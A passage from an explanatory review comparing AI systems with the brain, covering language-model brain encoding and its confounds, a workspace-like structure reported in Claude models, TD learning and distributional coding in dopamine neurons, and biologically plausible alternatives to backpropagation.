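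Goldstein and colleagues took this as direct evidence that the brain continuously predicts the next word. But neighbouring words carry information about each other. If a word is "Holmes", the previous one was quite likely "Sherlock". A regression can therefore use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener anticipated nothing. Goldstein and colleagues tried to correct for this, for example by dropping word pairs that occurred more than once.

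Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether the corrections work. They first found the same effects in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then replaced the brain recordings with the static vectors of the earlier words and with the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything. The coming word's vector predicted both before the word began, and did so better for predictable words, as it had with the brain recordings. Dropping repeated word pairs didn't remove the effects. Subtracting the part of each word's vector that was predictable from the previous word removed the effect from the earlier words' vectors, but not from the sound. The results were the same with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had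 used.

They also analysed recordings of 27 people who had listened to computer-generated speech, which lacks some of the ways that natural speakers blend one word into the next. Predictable words had no advantage in either the sound or the brain recordings. These recordings were much shorter per person, so an effect in the brain may have been too small to detect. Still, the brain results matched the sound results in both data sets, as would be expected if the stimulus caused them.

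The same explanation may also cover the wrong guesses, even though the listener never heard those words. GPT-2 computes its guesses from the preceding words, so a wrong guess also carries information about words that the brain was still processing. Schönmann and colleagues cite the effects of surprisal as evidence that the brain does predict language. They propose that future studies test whether brain activity before a word exceeds what the stimulus alone could explain. Their own MEG data showed no such excess, but recordings from electrodes on the brain are less noisy and might show it.

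### Forecasts several words ahead

Predictive coding suggests that higher brain areas should predict further ahead, and in more abstract terms, than a model trained to predict the next word. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) tested this with MRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. GPT-2's activity gave a brain score of up to 0.23, about 60% of the noise ceiling. The researchers then added GPT-2's representation of seven later words to its representation of the current one. Scores improved most, by 23% on average, when the added words were the second to eighth after the current one, the last of them about three seconds ahead.

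The best distance was slightly longer for frontal areas than for temporal areas, by about one word in one comparison. Representations from deeper layers worked best for higher areas. Forecasts of meaning helped most at eight words ahead, and forecasts of grammar at five. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to predict both the next word and a deep representation of the word eight places ahead. This improved its fit to some frontal and parietal areas by a little over 2% but made no significant difference in auditory areas.

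If Caucheteux and colleagues are right, the ordinary training objective matches only part of what the brain does. But the problem of neighbouring words also affects their 23% gain, since later words in a story carry information about the current ones. Random vectors did not improve the scores, so extra numbers alone cannot explain the gain, but related words still could. The retrained model is better evidence because future words are not fed into the comparison, but its gain was much smaller. The better fit could also come from richer features rather than from the model and the brain making similar forecasts.

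### Position, word rate and other simple explanations

Some high brain scores have little to do with language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined three sets of recordings used in *The neural architecture of language*, focusing on one in which people read short passages. Earlier analyses had split sentences randomly between fitting and testing, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as some fitting sentences. Brain signals drift slowly, so responses close together in time resemble each other. A feature that encoded only this closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did, and accounted for most of what the models explained.

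Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data. With this split, untrained models explained nothing in the brain data that sentence length and position in the passage did not. This undercuts the idea that the transformer's architecture is brain-like before training. For trained models, sentence length, position and static word vectors accounted for most of the score, while word sense and sentence structure added a small amount.

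Word rate causes a similar problem when people listen to stories. Fast speech puts more words into each MRI scan, which changes both the brain's response and the features researchers compute from the model. Hadidi and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple features such as word rate and position account for much of some brain scores. Caucheteux and colleagues had found that word rate alone predicted activity better in the language network than elsewhere, and the same was true of GPT-2. A high score in the language network is therefore not enough to show that a model processes language as people do.

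Still, simple features probably don't explain the whole match. Goldstein and colleagues compared static vectors with GPT-2's contextual ones, which differ each time a word occurs. When they swapped the contextual vectors between occurrences of the same word, such as "monkey" in two different sentences, the fit to the brain fell substantially. Word identity can't explain that drop, because the word stayed the same.

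*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. These models lost linguistic competence, especially on tasks involving meaning and grammar, and the researchers concluded that models need brain alignment to perform well. A more modest reading is that brains and models both have to represent meaning and grammar, so training a model to suppress whatever predicts brain activity also damages those representations. The result makes it less likely that brain scores reflect only word rate or position, but it doesn't show that brains and models share an objective.

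### Larger models and the language network

Early comparisons suggested that larger models are more brain-like. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) used representational similarity analysis to compare 23 language models with MRI recordings. Similarity increased with model size, with the amount of training data, and with further training to follow instructions and human preferences.

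AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested models of eight sizes at 34 points each over 300 billion tokens of training. Size did not reliably predict the fit to the language network once they controlled for the larger number of features that bigger models supply to the linear map. Better next-word prediction went with a better fit at first, but this relationship weakened once the models surpassed human proficiency.

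Their explanation relies on a distinction from Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, while functional competence is using language in the world, which also requires reasoning and factual knowledge. In people, the language network handles formal competence, and much of functional competence depends on other parts of the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that brain scores followed formal competence more closely than functional competence. Models acquire most of their formal competence early in training, and later training mainly adds knowledge and reasoning.

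This resembles the plateau in vision, but a model that becomes less like the language network may be acquiring abilities that people have elsewhere in the cortex, which recordings from the language network would miss. The link with word prediction may also be limited because language models learn to predict things such as line breaks, which Mahowald and colleagues note have no place in human linguistic competence. As models get better at prediction, more of the remaining improvement could come from patterns like these.

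### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a different kind of resemblance. They started with global workspace theory, which tries to explain why people have access to only some of what their brains process. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness. A few of their results at a time enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to the other processes. We can then report those results, hold them in mind and reason with them.

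Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They first measured how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, for the current token and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h is the list of numbers that the model holds at a given layer and token position. Multiplying J by the table that the model uses to turn its final activity into word scores gives one direction in the layer's activity for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along that direction tends to make the model output the token at some point. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

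Next the researchers changed these patterns to see how the model's answers would change. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the J-space contained "spider" although the word was not in the text. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. One swap could also affect several kinds of question, as when replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. However, only 76 of 192 swaps of this sort gave the intended answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength.

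Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space after the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely changed results on sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests. The J-space typically held about 25 active directions, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and worked like a workspace only in the middle layers.

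Unlike brain scores, which are only correlations, these experiments show what a representation does in the model by changing it. But they compare the model with a theory of the brain, not with the brain itself. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that not all researchers accept the theory. The Cogitate Consortium, which tested it against a rival theory, reported in 2025 that people's brains generally lacked the burst of activity the theory had predicted when a picture disappeared. If the theory is wrong about people, Claude could match it perfectly and still not resemble a brain. But a model that predicts brain recordings well, after proper controls, has captured something about brain activity whichever theory is right.

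The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Their method selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so the link with verbal report was partly built in, though the effects on reasoning were not. The architecture matches less well. The brain's workspace supposedly depends on signals that loop between areas and on separate specialised processors that compete for entry. Claude has no clearly separate processors of this kind, and the broadcasting happens in a single pass through its layers.

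Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic invited their commentary, and they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of its researchers. Some of the changes to the paper were responses to those questions. Their involvement makes it less likely that Anthropic misunderstood the theory, but it can't show whether the theory is true of people.

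## Reward learning algorithms and dopamine

The comparisons in vision and language mostly concern representations. For learning from reward, the match is in the learning rule, and researchers can check it against the firing of single cells. The rule comes from temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method engineers use in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The cells are dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which release the chemical messenger dopamine into the striatum (the main input area of the basal ganglia) and parts of the cortex.

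### From animal psychology to temporal-difference learning

If a light always comes before food, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If experimenters then add a sound, so that light and sound together come before the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. It is hard to explain if animals simply associate things that occur together, because the sound and the food occur together every time. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when a reward differs from what they expected:

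V ← V + α(r − V_total)

Here V is the prediction attached to one cue, r is the reward, V_total is the combined prediction from all the cues present, and α is the learning rate. Once the light alone predicts the food, the error in brackets is zero, so V for the sound does not increase.

This rule treats a whole trial as one event and ignores when the reward arrives. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to learning from moment to moment. Their learner predicts the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. It doesn't have to wait for those rewards before correcting itself, because a good prediction now should equal the next reward plus the discounted prediction a moment later. Any difference between the two is an error that it can use immediately:

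V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The part in square brackets is the TD error, a form of reward prediction error.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write that the method was "originally inspired by behavioral data". Its inventors were also thinking about neurons to some extent, since Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson titled a 1983 paper *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning problems*. But the recordings that linked dopamine neurons to prediction errors came later, so nobody copied the method from those cells.

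TD learning is therefore independent of the dopamine mechanism but not of the study of animals. An animal's behaviour depends on the learning rule its brain uses, so a rule designed to reproduce that behaviour is more likely than most to resemble the brain's. Wolfram Schultz, who made the key recordings, also used concepts from animal learning theory to study single neurons, according to his biography from the Society for Neuroscience (2022). That shared background may have made the match easier to notice, but it could not have caused the neurons to fire at the times TD learning predicts.

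### How the error moves from the reward to the cue

Suppose a cue appears at an unpredictable time, a short wait follows, and then the animal gets a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let the values of the cue and the wait both start at 0. The time before the cue keeps a value of 0, because nothing tells the animal when the cue will come. Each trial then has three errors:

| Trial | When the cue appears: V(cue) | When the wait begins: V(wait) − V(cue) | When the reward arrives: 1 − V(wait) |
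|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first trial, the reward is completely unexpected, and the error of 1 raises V(wait) to 0.5. In the second, reaching the wait is better than expected, which raises V(cue) to 0.25, and the error at the reward falls to 0.5. By the fifth trial, most of the error has moved to the cue. If the reward fails to come after long training, the error at the time it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

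Schultz had seen the same pattern in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its usual rate at the time the juice would have come. Nothing happened at that moment to cause the dip, so the brain must have been keeping track of when the juice was due. Between 55% and 80% of dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

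Schultz and colleagues interpreted the bursts and dips as TD errors and made further predictions. For example, if two lights in a row precede the juice, the burst should move to the first light, and leaving out the second light should cause a dip at the time it was due. In an article by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Read Montague recalls that journals rejected an earlier paper on the idea seven times before it appeared in 1996.

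One early result only partly fit the simplest form of the model. When experimenters gave the juice half a second early, the cells fired at the juice, as the theory predicts, but did not dip at the usual time. That form assigns a separate value to each moment after the cue, so it would still predict juice at the usual time and produce a dip. Schultz and colleagues had chosen it for convenience, since almost nothing was known about how the brain represents the time since a cue. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* argues that the brain must also learn its representation of time. The TD equation therefore makes no exact prediction about dopamine without an assumption about how the animal divides up time.

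### Distributional reinforcement learning

The TD rule learns an average. If a choice pays 10 or 0 with equal odds, its value settles around 5, a reward that the learner never actually gets. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the whole range of possible returns with their probabilities. With Z as the uncertain future return, R as the uncertain next reward and Z′ as the return from the next situation on, their equation has the same form as before:

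Z = R + γZ′

Here the two sides have to match as probability distributions, not just in their averages.

They tested the idea on Atari video games, starting from DQN, a deep network that DeepMind had trained to estimate the average return of each action. The new version, C51, instead gave a probability to each of 51 possible returns between −10 and 10. After each move, it multiplied the possible returns from the next situation by the discount factor γ, added the reward it had just received, and adjusted its earlier prediction towards the result. Across 57 games, C51's median score was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN. The mean was 701%, compared with 228%, but a few games with very high scores inflate the means.

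C51 still chose the action with the highest average return, so it is not obvious why the extra information helped. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that predicting many probabilities gives the network more to learn from. In Space Invaders, C51 also kept the outcomes of losing and surviving separate, whereas DQN would have averaged them into one number.

Bellemare and colleagues traced the idea to mathematical work of the 1970s and 1980s, not to neuroscience. But neuroscientists had come close to the same idea shortly before. The striatum has two main types of output cell, called D1 and D2 cells after their dopamine receptors, and dopamine changes their connections in opposite directions. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (Mikhael and Bogacz, 2016) proposed that the two types together could learn both the average of a reward and its spread.

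A second version of distributional reinforcement learning turned out to be more useful to neuroscientists. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, replaced the fixed list of returns with a set of predictions that cover different parts of the distribution, and this version beat C51 on Atari. A simple way to get such a set is to give each predictor two learning rates, α+ for rewards better than it predicted and α− for worse ones. When the reward is 10 or 0 with equal odds, the prediction V stops moving on average when the upward and downward corrections balance:

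½α+(10 − V) = ½α−V, so V = 10·α+/(α+ + α−)

With equal rates, the prediction settles at the average, 5. It settles at 7.5 if α+ is three times α−, and at 2.5 if the ratio is reversed. Together, predictors with many different ratios describe the whole distribution. Statisticians call these settling points expectiles, which generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median.

### The test in mouse dopamine neurons

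If the brain uses this method, the same reward should produce different errors in different dopamine neurons, whereas under the standard theory every neuron carries roughly the same error. A reward of 5 would produce a negative error in a neuron whose prediction had settled at 7.5 and a positive error in one whose prediction had settled at 2.5. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction with existing recordings from mice. The original experimenters had made dopamine neurons sensitive to light so that they could identify each one by whether it fired in response to a flash.

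In the first task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The researchers estimated each neuron's reversal point, the amount at which its response changed from a dip to a burst. Some neurons reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. At 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Noise could not easily explain this variation, because reversal points from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (R = 0.58). Differences between animals were not the cause either, because the mouse with the most recorded neurons had neurons of both kinds.

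The second task used smells that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. If the water is worth 10, the formula with unequal odds gives these predictions:

| Ratio of α+ to α− | 10% smell | 50% smell | 90% smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| 1:1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 1:3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

An optimistic neuron should therefore respond to the 50% smell almost as it does to the 90% smell, and a pessimistic one almost as it does to the 10% smell. Of 31 neurons from five mice, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, whereas chance would produce about 3 of either kind.

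The most specific prediction, about learning rates, was that neurons responding more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones would also have higher reversal points, and they did (P = 0.00008). Dabney and colleagues treated the reversal points as expectiles and used them to reconstruct the distribution of rewards. The reconstruction had several peaks in roughly the right places. They could not recover that shape from a simulation of ordinary TD learning.

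The theory had come from a program for playing video games, and these predictions could easily have failed. Earlier neuroscientists had seen the variation between dopamine neurons but treated it as noise or mentioned it in passing. Still, the evidence came from a few dozen neurons that others had recorded for a different purpose, and dopamine neurons also differ in ways other than optimism. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues report that different groups of dopamine neurons represented sounds, movements and rewards differently. Some of the variation may therefore be unrelated to a distribution of rewards.

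### The spread, size and timing of rewards

A stronger test is whether the striatum, which learns from dopamine, represents the spread of a reward as well as its average. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, taught mice that some smells meant 4 microlitres of water and others meant 2 or 6 with equal odds. The average was 4 microlitres either way, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both. But the activity of 13,997 striatal neurons differed between the two, according to the 2024 preprint by Lowet and colleagues. Activity was more similar for two smells with the same odds than for two with the same average but different odds.

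The difference was clear only across the whole population. Fewer single neurons tracked the spread than the researchers would have expected from smell preferences alone. D1 cells mainly represented the upper end of the distribution and D2 cells the lower end, which fits a model in which D1 cells learn more from good surprises and D2 cells more from bad ones. This may also help explain why D1 and D2 cells often fire together despite having opposite effects on action, which *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* lists among the facts that are hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning. If each type represents a different part of the distribution, there is a reason for both to be active at once.

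Destroying the dopamine inputs to the striatum in mice disorganised the representation of the spread of rewards but left that of the average intact. The disruption is good evidence that dopamine matters for learning distributions. The intact average fits poorly with the older theory that dopamine is mainly for learning the average, although the mice may have learned it in some other way.

Rewards also differ in when they arrive. A neuron that discounts the future heavily responds only to close rewards, while one that discounts it lightly also responds to distant ones. Comparing their responses distinguishes a small reward soon from a large one later, which a single value can't do. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) report that dopamine neurons jointly represent the size and delay of future rewards. The sample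 was again small, with 43 identified neurons in six mice. Margarida Sousa, the first author, told the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) that the project began when she saw a talk by Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, who had worked on the 2020 study.

Also in 2025, Paul Masset and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons discount the future at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task is related to its rate in another. The neuroscientists Kurth-Nelson and Redish had proposed a similar arrangement in 2009. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* showed that many TD learners with different values of γ would together produce hyperbolic discounting, in which each extra moment of delay matters less the longer the delay already is. With two learners, at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, extending a delay from one step to two reduces the average value by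 24%, while extending it from ten to eleven reduces it by 10%. Zeb Kurth-Nelson later became one of the lead authors of the 2020 study, so neuroscience and machine learning were hardly separate by then.

### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the whole account in 2022. They proposed that animals start from a reward and look back for its cause, and that dopamine signals the causal links they find. Put simply, their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), compares how often a cue came before a reward with how often it came before a random moment. If a tone came shortly before 90% of rewards but only 10% of random moments, the difference of 0.8 suggests a causal link. Such a tone would also predict reward, so under both accounts, dopamine neurons should respond to it in simple experiments.

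To distinguish between the accounts, Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times without any cue. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response to the sugar water should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect it in that setting. But the response grew with experience. Prediction errors might still explain this if the mice were learning what the sugar water was worth, or which sounds and sensations went with its delivery.

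Lechen Qian and colleagues gave a more direct reply in 2025. They taught mice that a smell predicted water, then added extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less at the smell and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different smell announced the extra water, neither changed. ANCCR failed to predict this pattern, while TD learning explained it if the model had a suitable representation of the time between trials. But defenders of TD learning can often rescue the theory from a bad result by changing how the model represents the animal's situation.

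The group behind ANCCR has continued to test it. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) links the gradual rise in dopamine that sometimes comes before a reward to timescales in the environment, such as the time between trials.

Other research looks for the circuit that calculates the error. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell and colleagues (2025) replaced a water reward with a flash of light that made dopamine fibres in the mouse striatum release dopamine. After a smell had repeatedly come before the flash, D1 cells responded more strongly to the smell, as they do when mice learn about real rewards. When the researchers stimulated the D1 cells directly, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quieter, as if the circuit were subtracting the previous value from the current one.

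Long stimulation allowed a more exact comparison. If the value stays at V and no reward comes, the TD error is γV − V, which is slightly negative and becomes more so as V rises. With γ = 0.9 and V = 10, for example, it is −1. Dopamine activity likewise settled below its usual rate, and faster stimulation lowered it further. Untrained mice showed the same responses, so at least part of the calculation seems to be built into the wiring.

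Mesa (2026) reports several researchers' reactions to this work in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton thinks it strengthens the prediction-error account. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, says the findings don't "totally rule out" his model, because it too requires the brain to subtract a previous value from a current one. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham would like to see whether stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices. Naoshige Uchida, who led the study, does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine.

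In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues come closer to what Costa asked for, although they stimulated dopamine neurons rather than D1 cells. Their mice kept adjusting their choices to obtain the stimulation, and signals for the value of each action appeared in the striatum. This shows that a burst of dopamine can teach an animal which action to prefer. It doesn't settle what causes such bursts naturally, which TD learning and ANCCR explain differently.

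The answer may also depend on where researchers measure dopamine. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) recorded dopamine release at several sites at once while mice learned about cues. In the striatum, dopamine mostly followed reward prediction errors. In the prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, it depended more on stimulus intensity. TD learning may therefore describe dopamine in the striatum better than in those two areas.

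## Backpropagation and how the cortex learns

A burst of dopamine reaches many cells at once. It can signal that an outcome was better than expected, but it can't identify which connections produced that outcome. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how each connection should change. It is harder in deep networks, where a connection in an early layer affects the output only through all the layers after it. Artificial networks solve this problem with backpropagation. Nobody knows how the cortex solves it, so the match between backpropagation and cortical learning is much less settled than the match for dopamine.

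### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output y:

h₁ = f(w₁x), h₂ = f(w₂x)

y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

Here f replaces negative sums by zero. Suppose x = 1, the input weights w₁ and w₂ are 1 and 0.5, and the output weights v₁ and v₂ are 2 and −1. The hidden units then have activities of 1 and 0.5, and the output is 1.5. If the correct answer t is 1 and the loss is ½(y − t)², backpropagation works back from the output like this:

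1. The error at the output is δ = y − t = 0.5.
2. The slope for each output weight is δ times the activity of its hidden unit, which gives 0.5 for v₁ and 0.25 for v₂.
3. The error of each hidden unit is δ times its output weight, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for h₁ and 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 for h₂.
4. The slope for each input weight is the hidden unit's error times x, which gives 1 for w₁ and −0.5 for w₂.

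With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves downhill by a tenth of its slope, and the output falls from 1.5 to 1.19. The first hidden unit becomes less active and the second more active, because the second pushes the output down. A single signal sent to both units could not have changed their activity in opposite directions.

In a deeper network, the third step repeats from layer to layer:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aₗ)

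Here δₗ contains the errors of the units in layer l, Wₗ₊₁ contains the weights from that layer to the next, and aₗ contains the summed input to each unit in layer l. ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and f′ is the slope of f, which is 1 for active units and 0 for silent ones.

Backpropagation came from numerical computing. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that it is a case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences, and later proposed it for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986 by showing that hidden units could learn useful representations. They were interested in brains, as part of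 a movement called connectionism that tried to explain the mind through networks of simple units. But they had no known brain mechanism to copy, and biologists soon objected that the brain couldn't work this way.

### The biological objections

Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, set out the case against backpropagation in *Nature* in 1989. Researchers still discuss three main objections:

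- **Symmetric weights.** In the example, the second hidden unit's error depends on its output weight of −1. A synapse passes signals in one direction only, so a separate feedback connection would have to carry the error back and somehow have the same strength.
- **Separate phases.** The network first computes its output and then stops to send errors back. There is no good evidence that the cortex alternates between the two.
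- **Signed errors.** Errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate.

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues treat the need for signed signals as a weaker objection on its own. They are more worried that backpropagation sends errors back without affecting the units' activity, whereas known feedback in the brain does affect the activity of the neurons it reaches.

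### Proposed approximations

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, removes the need for symmetric weights. It sends errors back through fixed random weights, so the 2 and −1 in the third step might become 0.3 and 0.8. At first, the second hidden unit would change in the wrong direction. But when the output is too low, a unit with a positive feedback weight becomes more active, and its output weight then rises faster because the change is proportional to its activity. Over time, the output weights tend to line up with the feedback weights, and the errors become useful. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer, so no layer has to wait for another.

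Feedback weights can also learn to match the forward ones. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (2024) describes two methods. In weight mirroring, the network learns the feedback weights from noise in a separate phase. The Kolen–Pollack rule applies the same change to the forward and feedback weights at each step and lets both decay. If both lose 1% of their strength per step, less than 1% of the original difference between them remains after 500 steps. Both methods still send signed errors along a separate pathway.

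Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. Its feedback connections learn to approximately invert each layer, so given the activity a layer should have had, they produce the activity the layer below would have needed. Each layer then changes its weights to get closer to its target. This avoids both symmetric weights and a special signal for errors, though standard versions still have separate phases.

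Predictive coding networks, which neuroscientists first used to explain perception, make the learning itself local. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that they can approximate backpropagation. During learning, the input units stay at the given input and the output units at the correct answer, while the units in between adjust their activity to reduce the total prediction error:

E = ½ Σ ‖xₗ − Wₗ f(xₗ₋₁)‖²

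Here xₗ is the activity of layer l, and Wₗ f(xₗ₋₁) is the previous layer's prediction of that activity. The remaining errors resemble those in backpropagation, and each connection can change using only the activity on either side of it.

The two methods give exactly the same weight changes only under special conditions. Max, Jaras and colleagues explain in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) that the network must either keep using its original predictions after its activity has changed, or settle in a peculiar way for a short time. Robert Rosenbaum, who reviewed the mathematics in 2022, questioned whether such a network is any more realistic than backpropagation.

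Another idea is that neurons receive errors and other signals in different parts of the cell, rather than at different times. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Input from lower areas arrives near their cell bodies, and feedback from higher areas arrives at their apical dendrites, the branches that reach towards the brain's surface. If the apical dendrites collected the errors, a cell could process input and learn at the same time.

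Max and colleagues argue that the leading models of this kind require local inhibitory cells to copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly. In their simulations, these models also failed to scale beyond two brain areas. Their own model represents errors in separate cells, since neurons in the upper layers of many cortical areas respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli. It learns continuously, without phases, and they report that it performs about as well as ordinary networks across many areas. However, the model's error cells can have negative outputs. A real neuron could only approximate this by firing above and below a baseline rate, as dopamine neurons do.

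### Performance on large tasks

Bartunov and colleagues ran the first demanding test of these ideas. They argued that people learn complex tasks that evolution never prepared them for, so a good theory of learning in the brain should also work on difficult problems. One could reply that the brain has advantages, such as innate structure, that a simple test network lacks. The team avoided convolution because it requires many neurons to share exactly the same weights. Instead, they let each unit learn its own weights for a small part of the image.

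Feedback alignment and some forms of target propagation came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and small photographs. On ImageNet they did very badly. The table shows how often each method's first guess was right, along with later results that Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, collected:

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
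| Target propagation, best version (2018) | 1.7% | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment (2018) | 6.9% | 28.6% |
| Weight mirroring (2019) | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment, best version (2024) | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Forward-Forward, improved version (2025) | 26.2% | 76.2% |

Product feedback alignment is another way to avoid symmetric weights. Forward-Forward, which Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false examples. The figure used for comparison with Forward-Forward comes from a standard network, and the comparison may not be like-for-like.

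The methods that nearly match backpropagation still send errors back through the network, so they answer only the objection about symmetric weights. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule (one that sends no error signal back through the network) that matches backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a large language model. Predictive coding networks had reached about 15 layers on a smaller version of ImageNet. The version of predictive coding that is equivalent to backpropagation needed about 100 times as much computing.

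Direct feedback alignment has also improved. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, replaced its fixed random weights with small networks that learn to predict the correct answer from each layer's activity. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a convolutional network from 44.2% to 61.3%, compared with 69.2% for backpropagation. The accuracy of a small vision transformer rose from 0.7% to 66.3%, compared with 73.6% for backpropagation. But Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules and still used backpropagation inside them. On a smaller set of photographs, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5% when they divided a network into 16 modules instead of 4. The result is better evidence for a faster way to train networks than for a rule the brain could use.

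The failures don't show that local rules are inherently weak. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's chips favour backpropagation's large batches of dense calculations and handle sparse local updates poorly. Engineers have also spent decades adapting network designs to backpropagation. Still, success on small tasks doesn't guarantee success on harder ones. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* reports a local method that beat backpropagation on six of seven image collections, but all seven were much easier than ImageNet.

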